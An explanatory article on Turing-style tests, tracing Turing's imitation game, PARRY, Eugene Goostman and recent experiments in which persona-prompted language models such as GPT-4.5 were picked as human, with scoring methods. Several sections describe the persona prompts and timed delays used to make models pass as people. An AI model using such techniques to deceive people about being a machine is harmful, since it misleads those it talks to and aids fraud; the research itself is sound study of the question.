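# Turing-style tests as a measure of how human-like AI behaviour is

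## What these tests are and what they are used to measure

In a Turing-style test, people try to tell machines from humans by their behaviour. A judge reads, hears or talks to one or more participants, called witnesses, and says which are human and which are machines. If judges take a machine for a person about as often as they take real people for people, its behaviour passes as human, at least with those judges and under those conditions. The test is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described the first version in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers still disagree about whether it settles that question. Many of those who run such tests now use them instead to measure how human-like a system's behaviour is.

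### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game for three people. An interrogator (the judge) sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and puts typed questions to both. The interrogator then has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the game was played with a man and a woman.

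That phrase contains a scoring rule. The machine succeeds if it causes as many mistakes as a man does when he tries to pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a later reprint of Turing's paper, defends this reading against a biographer who had dismissed the opening game as a red herring. Turing never said how often the man would succeed, and he was inconsistent about who plays. Later in the paper, a man plays against the machine, with no woman involved. In 1952 he described another version, in which the machine has to fool a good part of a jury of people who are not experts on machines. Most researchers now use "Turing test" to mean a simplified version in which the judge questions one human and one machine, knowing that there is one of each, and says which is the human.

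Turing's game rewarded resemblance to a person over ability from the start. In one of his sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. A quick, correct answer would have been a less convincing imitation of a person. Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and fail the test for that reason, but he accepted this limitation.

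Turing also noted that one could run the experiment immediately with a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. He did not pursue the idea because he was concerned with imaginable computers, not those already working. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers assess AI systems, Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a philosophical instrument and that later readers mistook it for an actual test.

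### How a forecast became a pass mark

The most quoted number in the paper comes from a forecast Turing made before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not say that a machine that reached this level would pass the test, and he had already given a different criterion, that the machine should cause as many mistakes as the man does. A judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell the two witnesses apart much better than by guessing, which would be right half the time.

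If interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time, they are wrong at least 30% of the time. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and Huma Shah, who together organised several public Turing tests in Britain, treated 30% as the pass mark. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) state that a machine passes if interrogators fail to make the right identification more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. In a companion article, *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argue that he set out parameters for his test nowhere else. This argument is weak because Turing did state a criterion elsewhere, a comparative one, and its lack of a number does not turn his forecast into a pass mark.

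### PARRY, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Controlled experiments modelled on Turing's test began in the early 1970s with PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford University wrote to simulate a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. PARRY classified each line from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, raised or lowered three variables labelled fear, anger and mistrust, and chose a reply from lists of ready-made sentences. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) decided beforehand that the simulation would count as successful if psychiatrists could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's.

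In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists interview one patient and the program PARRY by teletype, without telling them that a program was involved. They then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right and 35 wrong. These judges had only read other people's interviews, and Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves.

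A paranoid patient is also easy for a program to imitate, because evasions and abrupt changes of subject are in character. Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1960s program ELIZA played a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, parodied PARRY by announcing a model of infantile autism that needed only a typewriter and responded to nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for the trick of choosing a character whose normal behaviour hides the machine's faults.

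A program using the same trick won the first Loebner Prize, a contest that Hugh Loebner established and that ran from 1991 to 2019. Shieber was a referee at the first event, in Boston on 8 November 1991. Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement and chosen for their lack of expertise in computing, talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The rules limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its non sequiturs counted as on topic. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. Three took Cynthia Clay, a person answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much. Later contests dropped the restriction on topics, and the programs did not obviously do better. According to Discover's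 *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, the 2008 winner, Elbot, deceived three of twelve judges.

Eugene Goostman was a program that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa. Warwick and Shah entered it with four other programs in a two-day event at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Each of 30 judges met every program once, on a split screen alongside a hidden human, and had five minutes to talk to both. Twenty judges identified Goostman as a machine and ten did not. The University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) presented the 30% rule as though it were Turing's own, reported that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and declared the test passed for the first time.

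Objections came within days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, and Murray Shanahan, whose view is reported in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, pointed out that Turing had never set a 30% pass mark. Shieber, in the blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), argued that a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance, whereas these judges had identified Goostman as a machine almost 70% of the time. He also cited an estimate by one of the judges, Luke Hunsberger, that a judge managed only four or five exchanges with each witness. Like PARRY, Goostman had a persona that made its mistakes easier to forgive, in this case a boy writing in a foreign language. When Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel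 has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

Even if one accepts the 30% threshold, Goostman's result is fragile. One more correct verdict would have left it at exactly 30%, and the announced rule required more. The score sheets also let judges answer "unsure", which Warwick and Shah count as a failure to identify the machine, so the ten failures may include judges who did not believe they had met a boy. Goostman's would also not have been the first pass on those terms, since half the judges took the 1991 Loebner winner for human. The organisers fairly answered that their judges could ask about anything, and that direct comparison with a human had proved harder for machines than being questioned alone. These differences make the event a better test than the 1991 one in Boston, but they have no bearing on the pass mark.

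### From testing intelligence to scoring human-likeness

Warwick and Shah, who announced the pass, wrote that passing has no relationship with human-like intelligence beyond a machine's being reasonably effective in short conversations. Progress in AI has since led others to a similar view for a different reason. Language models can now beat real people at the test, as in a 2026 experiment where judges picked one model as the human 73% of the time. The same models answer many questions faster and more accurately than people do. The test is a poor gauge of their intelligence because they can fail it by knowing too much. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen, a co-author of that experiment, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*.

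On this reading, the test does not measure whether answers are correct. For example, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) extends the method from conversation to tasks such as describing pictures, where two witnesses may list different objects in the same scene and both be correct. The judge has to decide only whether a human or a machine produced each list.

Several groups have a use for such a score, though not all for the same reason. Game developers want players to accept a computer-controlled character as a fellow player, and Hernández-Orallo lists a contest for this, the BotPrize, among the descendants of Turing's game. Makers of voice systems want speech that doesn't sound synthetic to listeners. In both cases, the audience's impression is a large part of what the developer is selling, so a judge's verdict comes close to measuring the product itself.

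Other users need a model to behave like a person as well as sound like one. A company that builds a booking assistant may test it on a user simulator, a model that plays the customer, because thousands of trial conversations with real customers would be slow and expensive. Some social scientists give surveys to language models in place of human respondents. If the simulated people do not choose, complain and change their minds as real people would, the company will fix the wrong faults and the social scientists will publish wrong results, even if the conversations sound natural.

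### Seeming human and behaving as humans do

Suppose a bakery assistant answers two phone calls, one from a customer and one from a program playing a customer, and guesses which caller was the person. In this Turing-style test, the assistant is the judge and the callers are the witnesses. The program says "um", mentions the rain and asks whether the rye bread has seeds in it, and the assistant picks it as the human. The program has high perceived humanness, meaning that judges take its behaviour to be human.

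Suppose the rye bread has sold out, and half of real customers choose another loaf, many hang up and a few argue. The program always chooses another loaf and thanks the assistant. Plenty of people do the same, so the assistant couldn't identify the program from a single call, but a bakery that planned its baking around a hundred such calls would misjudge its customers. The program has low fidelity, meaning that its behaviour does not closely match what real people do in the same situation, whether or not a judge notices. A program can also have high fidelity and still be easy to detect. One with a flat synthetic voice might switch loaves, hang up and argue in the right proportions, yet the assistant would recognise it as a program within seconds.

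A Turing-style test directly measures how human an AI seems to judges. It can serve as evidence of fidelity, meaning how closely the AI's behaviour matches human behaviour, only if judges can notice the differences that matter and recognise them as signs of a machine.

An early experiment with PARRY suggests that these tests can fail to distinguish a carefully built simulation from random output. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) describe a version they built to produce PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. They paired its transcripts with those of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 identified the machine and 35 did not. The random version did as well as the original program, which Colby's group had worked on for years.

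Colby and Hilf had also asked for ratings of the replies on separate scales. Psychiatrists gave the random version an average of about 4.9 for bizarreness, against 2.4 for the patients, and rated it well above the patients for thought disorder and failure to understand language. In another mailing, the ordinary PARRY differed from patients on seven of twelve scales. Its replies struck the psychiatrists as more suspicious, angrier and less delusional than the patients' replies. These ratings are impressions from a few dozen people per scale, not a direct measurement of what patients do. Even so, they distinguished the patients from both programs, which the psychiatrists' verdicts on which respondent was the machine had not done. The psychiatrists could evidently see that the random replies were strange, but had no way of knowing that the stranger replies came from the machine rather than the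 paranoid patient.

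## How a test is run: one partner, two partners or a transcript

The psychiatrists who judged PARRY by post could not question it themselves, which made the program's task easier. Verdicts depend on how a test is run as well as on the machine. Whoever sets up a test must decide how many witnesses each judge meets, whether the judge can ask questions and for how long, who takes part, what they gain from a correct verdict, and what instructions the machine receives. Some of these choices have changed scores by more than the difference between an older language model and a newer one.

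### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had judges hold typed conversations of up to five minutes with a person, ELIZA, or one of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An earlier version under the same title, by Jones and Bergen (2024), reports that the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a hundred served as human witnesses and were told to persuade the judge that they were human, and about four hundred judged one conversation each.

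The score in such a test is the pass rate, the share of a witness's conversations in which the judge decides the witness is human. GPT-4 had a pass rate of 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people only 67%. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with undergraduates and gave the newer GPT-4o the same instructions, its pass rate was 77%, compared with 71% for people.

Judges in the first experiment mistook a third of the real people for machines, so a machine's pass rate means little unless it is compared with the human rate. GPT-4's 54% was not statistically different from the 50% expected if judges guessed at random, so Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass, but it was well below the human rate.

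A judge with one witness also doesn't know how common machines are. The instructions in this experiment said only that the witness would be a human or an AI, chosen at random. Three in four judges met a machine, but judges called nearly half of all witnesses human. If they had known the proportion of machines, they might have been more suspicious of everyone, which would have lowered the pass rates of both people and machines.

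The standard three-party test, with one human and one machine, removes that uncertainty and lets the judge compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. But the machine's score then depends partly on how human that person seems, which is one reason Jones and Bergen had started with a single witness.

They moved to two witnesses in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a preprint from March 2025. PNAS published it in May 2026, with a further experiment, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge wrote to both witnesses on a split screen, and both tried to appear human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis.

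The machine was one of four programs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played some games with a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular kind of person) and some without one. GPT-4o played only without one. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, was included to check the judges, because if they could not tell it from a person, their failure to tell a modern model from a person would mean little.

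The score here is the win rate, the share of verdicts that pick the machine as the human, with 50% as chance. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% and LLaMa-3.1 had 56%. Without it, their rates fell to 36% and 38%. GPT-4o had 21% and ELIZA 23%. Because the judge must pick one of the two partners as the human, the people paired with GPT-4.5 under the persona prompt were picked only 27% of the time.

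Jones and Bergen regard the three-party test as more demanding, and earlier results suggest the same. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, cite one three-party experiment in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time, and another in which they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine conversations out of ten. Those experiments also differed from the two-party ones in length and in the models' instructions, so it is unclear from them how much of the difficulty comes from the second witness.

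### Live questioning or a transcript

A researcher can also give judges a finished conversation to read. Any number of people can read the same transcript, so the researcher doesn't have to run a new conversation for each judge. This format also resembles a common situation online, where people read exchanges between strangers without joining in.

Rathi (2025), in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, showed new judges transcripts from a Turing-style test. These judges were less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and their overall accuracy was below chance. They judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people, as did two language models acting as judges. If the new judges had only lacked information, they should have done about as well as guessing, so something in the transcripts was misleading them.

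The live judges had an advantage because they could follow up an odd reply or change the subject when the witness seemed too comfortable. Someone reading a transcript has only the answers to another person's questions. A good score with readers is therefore weak evidence that a system would pass when questioned directly, though it may predict quite well how the system would appear to bystanders.

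*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a format in between. In this three-party test, run in Finnish, the judge wrote a question, the software sent it to both witnesses, and the two answers appeared on the screen together. The judge could not watch either witness typing. The judge gave a provisional verdict after each question and a final one after at least three.

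### How long the conversation lasts

The largest experiment, a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", also had some of the shortest conversations. Players had two minutes with an anonymous partner, taking strict turns and sending short messages. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people held over ten million conversations in the game's first month. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a program.

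Tests now conventionally last five minutes, the figure in Turing's forecast. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had a median of only eight messages, about four from each side, so critics could reasonably suspect that the judges had run out of time.

To meet that objection, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 people from Prolific. It had a fifteen-minute limit, and judges could not end conversations early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 had a win rate of 59.3%, LLaMa-3.1 55.6% and ELIZA 16.8%. Judges still could not tell the person from either modern model.

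GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games and GPT-5 won 59.3% of its fifteen-minute games, but the extra time can't be assumed to explain the drop because the model also changed. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they were tested at both lengths. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt won 64.7% of its five-minute games, nine points more than in the longer ones, and ELIZA won 27.4%, about eleven points more. With so few games, these differences could be due to chance, but both suggest that extra time helps judges a little.

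Minutes are also a poor measure of how much questioning a test involves. In the Finnish test, judges asked only about five questions each on average, although games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than any at San Diego. Each participant was judging one pair of witnesses while answering another judge's questions. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, did well under those conditions. Judges got 17 of the 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and Segersven and Henttonen classed the other three as undecided because the judges had marked them as uncertain.

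Rahimov and colleagues attribute the 97% detection of GPT-4 Turbo to the lack of a time limit in that experiment. But judges in the Finnish study had no time limit either and were right about half the time, which counts against time alone as the explanation, though the two studies tested different models. None of these studies tried conversations of several hours with a current model, which Jones and Bergen suggest would reveal more about long-running fraud.

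### Who judges, and who sits beside the machine

The students and the Prolific participants in the three-party study played the same game under nearly the same conditions, but every machine did worse against the students.

| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
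| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

LLaMa-3.1's overall 56% is close to an even split between model and person, but it averages two rather different results. Prolific participants chose the model over the real person about two times in three, while students chose it slightly less than half the time. Whether the models failed without a persona prompt also depended on the population. Students identified the person significantly more often than chance against either model, but Prolific participants did not.

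Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more common ground with each other. A student can ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang and expect a fellow student to know. This would make students both better judges and better witnesses. The experiment cannot separate these effects because each group supplied its own judges and human witnesses. Testing each effect would require having students judge Prolific participants and vice versa.

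If shared background helps protect people from being fooled, a test in a small language community should be hard for a machine to pass. Segersven and Henttonen expected this of Finnish because models are trained on less Finnish text than English, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. They preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance, but the judges did not. Most of the participants, drawn from a database at Tampere University, already used language models, so unfamiliarity with AI does not obviously explain the result.

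Knowing about AI has not reliably helped in other tests either. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that in an earlier public two-party test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more often right. In the 2024 experiment, self-reported knowledge made no difference, and in the three-party study neither knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. The participants were ordinary volunteers who rated themselves. People who study language models for a living might do much better, and Jones and Bergen list a panel of such experts among the things still to try.

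Rahimov and colleagues object to having the same people alternate between judging and being judged. They argue that players who read instructions for both roles may confuse the two, and that someone who has caught one model may look for the same signs in the next and miss a model that behaves differently. The San Diego participants were not told after each round whether they had been right, which limits this kind of learning, but they could still form theories.

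### What a correct verdict is worth

In Turing's parlour game, the woman tries to help the interrogator, but a paid volunteer has less reason to do so. The students at San Diego received course credit and the Prolific participants were paid, with no bonus for accurate verdicts, so a human witness lost nothing by sending a few bored replies.

In what Rahimov and colleagues call an enhanced test, the judge chatted in two windows, one connected to a person and the other to a program. To give the judge and the human witness a stake in the outcome, the researchers paid each of them a bonus equal to their basic fee if the judge identified the person and the program correctly. Each participant saw instructions for only one role and had to pass a short quiz before starting. Conversations lasted five minutes. For comparison, the researchers also ran a simple test in which other participants had two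 minutes in a single chat window and received a fixed payment.

Both tests used Llama 3.2 1B. In some conversations it had instructions to imitate a person's typing errors, hesitation and sarcasm, and in others it had no such instructions. The share of correct verdicts was as follows.

| Test | Without persona prompt | With persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one chat, two minutes, no bonus | 68% (28 of 41) | 44% (18 of 41) |
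| Enhanced: two chats, five minutes, bonus | 93% (27 of 29) | 71% (22 of 31) |

The improvement is large, but it is impossible to say how much of it came from the bonus, because the number of witnesses, the length, the quiz and the bonus all changed together. The two rows also measure different things. In the simple test the partner was always a machine, though the participants did not know it, so a person who answered "AI" without reading the conversation would have been right every time. In the enhanced test the same person would have had to guess between two windows and would have been right half the time.

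The models also differ in size. Llama 3.2 1B has about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, while the LLaMa model at San Diego has 405 billion. Judges were right 71% of the time about the small model with its persona prompt, so its win rate was 29%, against 56% for the large one. Either the bonus or the size of the model could explain that gap. Rahimov and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might do better. An experiment that paid half its judges and witnesses for correct verdicts, and changed nothing else, would settle the matter. Jones and Bergen also name incentives as a question for future work.

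Rahimov and colleagues go further and say that a machine should never score above 50%, so any experiment in which it does must be flawed. They also regard ELIZA's wins as a sign of poor conditions. Careless judging pulls scores towards 50%, so it could explain at least part of ELIZA's 23% but cannot easily explain GPT-4.5's 73%. The judges evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which a machine may fit better than a particular person does.

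### Instructions and reply times

In their 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen tried many sets of instructions on GPT-4. The best set had a pass rate of 49.7%, and they adapted it into the persona prompt for the 2024 experiment. They printed the prompt in full, and it has three parts.

- **A character.** The model is to be young, casual and a little cheeky, to type mostly in lowercase with little punctuation, and to use a word or two where a sentence isn't needed. It should be bad at maths and willing to admit ignorance. It should not overdo the slang or the spelling mistakes, especially at the start.
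- **The rules of the game**, in the words that the human participants saw.
- **Useful facts**, such as what the screen looks like, what the participants are earning, and which news stories have appeared since the model's training ended. The software added a common American first name, a city and the local time.

For the three-party study, Jones and Bergen compared five prompts and seven models in a preliminary round and kept the best combinations. The persona was now an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the version without a persona, they still told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and they gave it the same kind of background facts, leaving out only the advice on how to behave.

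An instant reply would reveal that a partner was a machine, whatever the reply said. In their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen therefore delayed each of the model's messages by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character in the message, about 0.03 seconds per character in the message it answered, and a random pause to simulate thinking. A thirty-character reply to a forty-character question took about eleven seconds before the thinking pause. The software also showed a "typing" animation on the same schedule for people and machines, and made judges wait as long for a machine partner as others had recently waited for a human one. In the Finnish test, the two answers appeared together, so judges could not compare their speed, and the software told the model to write about as many words as the person had.

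When timing is controlled for, the persona prompt has the largest effect of any single factor in the three-party study. It added 37 points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to LLaMa-3.1's. Without it, GPT-4.5 was only 15 points ahead of the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 21%, and neither did significantly better than ELIZA. That 21% is a poor guide to how human GPT-4o can seem, because judges took it for a human 77% of the time in the two-party test with undergraduates, where it had a persona prompt.

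### Whether the pass belongs to the model or to the prompt's authors

If a model passes only after two cognitive scientists have told it to be terse and bad at maths, they may deserve some of the credit for knowing what seems human. Rahimov and colleagues make this criticism of "Human or Not?", whose bots had invented backstories, slang and deliberate delays. They argue that such additions test deception strategies rather than the AI's own ability to converse like a person. Segersven and Henttonen worry that the researcher who writes the prompt contributes to the performance being measured, which makes results hard to compare between studies.

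Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting it, and that this would not change anyone's conclusion about what the system can do. They concede that the failure without a persona is informative, because the models evidently could not work out on their own what would make them seem human. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen also distinguishes being able to appear human from being able to figure out what that takes.

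The reply succeeds if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, because a fraudster with a good prompt is as dangerous as one with a specially trained model. It is less convincing if the score is meant to show what the model has learned about people, since training the persona in would only move the researchers' advice from the prompt to the training data. Either way, the 73% win rate is a result for GPT-4.5 with that prompt, and a different prompt needs a new test. Di Maio and colleagues likewise describe prompting in the San Diego experiments as part of the system.

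Jones and Bergen also point out that the human witnesses had no such instructions. They suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

The Finnish test bears directly on the dispute because the model wrote its own instructions. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that the human participants received, and asked it for a prompt that would let a language model play the part credibly. They changed only the rule about length. With this prompt the model did as well as people, so a newer model may no longer need a researcher to invent its character. The evidence is thin, though, because the test had only 36 judges and no weak program like ELIZA for comparison, which makes it hard to tell how many of them could have detected any machine at all. ChatGPT 5.2's training data may also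 have included descriptions of the earlier persona prompts, in which case some of the advice in its prompt would still come from Jones and Bergen.

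## How the verdicts become a score

Comparing results from different tests requires a score, a margin of error, and an estimate of the score a machine would get if judges could not tell it from a person. A machine may score well because it resembles a person, because judges tend to answer "human", or because the experiment is too small to detect the difference.

### Pass rates, win rates and the 50% mark

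A two-party test gives a pass rate (how often judges call a witness human), and a three-party test gives a win rate (how often they pick the machine, rather than the person, as the human).

Every three-party verdict is a win for one witness and a loss for the other, so the share of correct verdicts is 100% minus the machine's win rate. Judges who see no difference between the two witnesses will be right about half the time, regardless of how common or capable they think machines are, so 50% is a natural benchmark for the win rate.

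A pass rate has no such mark. A judge who calls everyone human gives every machine a pass rate of 100%. A suspicious judge who calls nine witnesses in ten machines gives a perfect copy of a person a pass rate of only 10%. Neither judge can tell people from machines, and the sign of it is that real people get the same rate as the machine. If judges meet equal numbers of each, then:

share correct = 50% + (human pass rate − machine pass rate) ÷ 2

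In the 2024 experiment, judges answered "human" for 54% of their conversations with GPT-4 and 67% of those with real people, so their accuracy was 56.5% if the two groups count equally. Jones and Bergen defend 50% as the pass mark for a two-party test because it means that judges do no better than chance at identifying machines. That holds for the verdicts on machines but leaves out the verdicts on people. Other judges, randomly assigned to question real people, answered "human" significantly more often. As a group, then, the judges could tell people from GPT-4 to some extent.

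The human pass rate can also change while the machines stay the same. Jones and Bergen expect people to mistake each other for machines more often as they come to think more highly of AI. If the human rate fell to 50%, a model whose rate stayed at 54% would score higher than people without having improved.

Judges' expectations can shift during an experiment. In the public test of 2023, players often met one machine after another because nobody else was online, and some reported that they had begun to assume their partner was not human. Jones and Bergen therefore discarded 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the judge's last three partners had been machines. A three-party test avoids this problem.

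### How precise a win rate is

Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 111 of 147 games, or 75.5%. Another 147 games would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of an experiment. One common version, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p and the number of games n:

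(p + 1.96² ÷ 2n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + 1.96² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ n)

For 111 wins in 147 games, the interval runs from about 68% to 82%, entirely above 50%, so guessing is a poor explanation of the result. Jones and Bergen note that nobody seems to have required a machine to beat people to pass, but that beating them is statistically more robust than a tie. A win rate this high also means that the model was not indistinguishable from a person, because someone who reversed every verdict would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

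LLaMa-3.1 with the same prompt won 49 of 108 games among students (45.4%, with an interval from about 36% to 55%). If the students had been guessing, the model would have won 49 games or fewer about one time in five. Researchers usually call a result significant only if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so this win rate is not significantly below 50%. The model therefore passed under Jones and Bergen's criterion.

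But the interval also includes 40%, at which judges would be right three times out of five, so 108 games are too few to distinguish a model that students fail to detect from one that they detect with modest success. "Not significantly below 50%" means only that the experiment did not find a difference, and small experiments often miss real ones. If a model's true win rate were 38%, a test with 108 games would show it to be significantly below 50% about four times in five, but a test with 20 games would do so only about one time in six. The model would usually pass the smaller test because the researchers had collected so little data.

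Jones and Bergen acknowledge this difficulty and respond with the results for ELIZA, a 1960s program that won 11 of its 60 games among students (18%, with an interval from about 11% to 30%). The same kind of judge, using the same software, could evidently recognise a bad imitation, so widespread random clicking cannot explain LLaMa's near tie. This does not show that these judges could recognise a good imitation, since people who notice a large difference may still miss a small one. ELIZA fell 32 points short of chance, and LLaMa fell less than five points short.

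In 2024 Jones and Bergen acknowledged that a critic could always ask for a more demanding control, and their later experiment happens to contain one. Without the persona prompt, LLaMa won only 14 of 53 games among students, so those judges could detect a modern language model when its instructions were less helpful. This is better evidence of their skill than ELIZA's failure, but it doesn't show whether they could detect smaller differences.

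In the 2024 experiment, judges who took GPT-4 for a human reported an average confidence of 73%, which is another reason to doubt that they answered at random. They apparently believed they had noticed something, but their confidence is weak evidence that they had noticed anything that separates people from machines.

### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to see a difference from the habit of favouring one answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formulas to a different problem, how language models decide whether to act, in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*.

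The theory assumes that each witness gives the judge some amount of evidence of being human. These amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for people and one for machines, whose centres may differ. The judge answers "human" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. Response bias, or the criterion c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the centres.

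In a two-party test, H is the human pass rate and F is the machine's. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

A d' of zero means judges cannot tell people from machines, and a negative d' means the machines seem more human than the people. A negative c means judges lean towards answering "human". Some papers, including *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), count the machine as the signal instead, which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

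For the 2024 experiment, z(67%) is 0.44 and z(54%) is 0.10, so d' is 0.34 and c is −0.27. The small positive d' means the judges could tell GPT-4 from people slightly better than chance, and the negative c means they leaned towards calling both human.

The theory also predicts how the same judges would do in a three-party test. There the judge receives evidence from both witnesses and picks the one with more. The difference between the two amounts is on average d', and because both vary, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The judge is right when the human's evidence exceeds the machine's, so:

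share correct = Φ(d' ÷ √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a share. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies how language models tell AI texts from human ones, uses the same relation in the other direction. It obtains d' from the chance that a model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text.

For GPT-4, the formula gives 59% correct, or a win rate of about 41%. The table gives the formula's results for four machines from the two-party tests.

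| Machine | Pass rate | Human pass rate | d' | c | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 0.17 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | −0.22 | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | −0.27 | 41% |
| GPT-4o, with students | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | −0.65 | 55% |

Only ELIZA allows a rough check of the prediction, because the others had different instructions in the three-party study or did not take part. ELIZA won 27% of its games among Prolific participants (interval about 18% to 39%), and the interval includes the predicted 20%.

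The values of c are harder to compare. The judges who met ELIZA and GPT-4 came from the same population and had the same instructions, yet c is positive for one group and negative for the other. Both groups may still have used the same threshold, because c is measured from the midpoint between the human and machine curves. That midpoint moves when the machine changes, and ELIZA's curve is much further from the human one than GPT-4's is. Dong and colleagues similarly warn that, in benchmarks, a criterion calculated this way depends on the mix of examples.

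*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that people told GPT-4's responses from human ones with a d' of 1.36 in one task and 1.10 in another, and did not consistently favour either answer. Those values would correspond to about 83% and 78% correct in a paired choice. By comparison, the 2024 judges could barely detect GPT-4 with its persona prompt.

These calculations assume the two curves have the same width. A model that plays the same character in every conversation may well vary less than a hundred different people do, in which case a d' based on one pair of rates is only an approximation.

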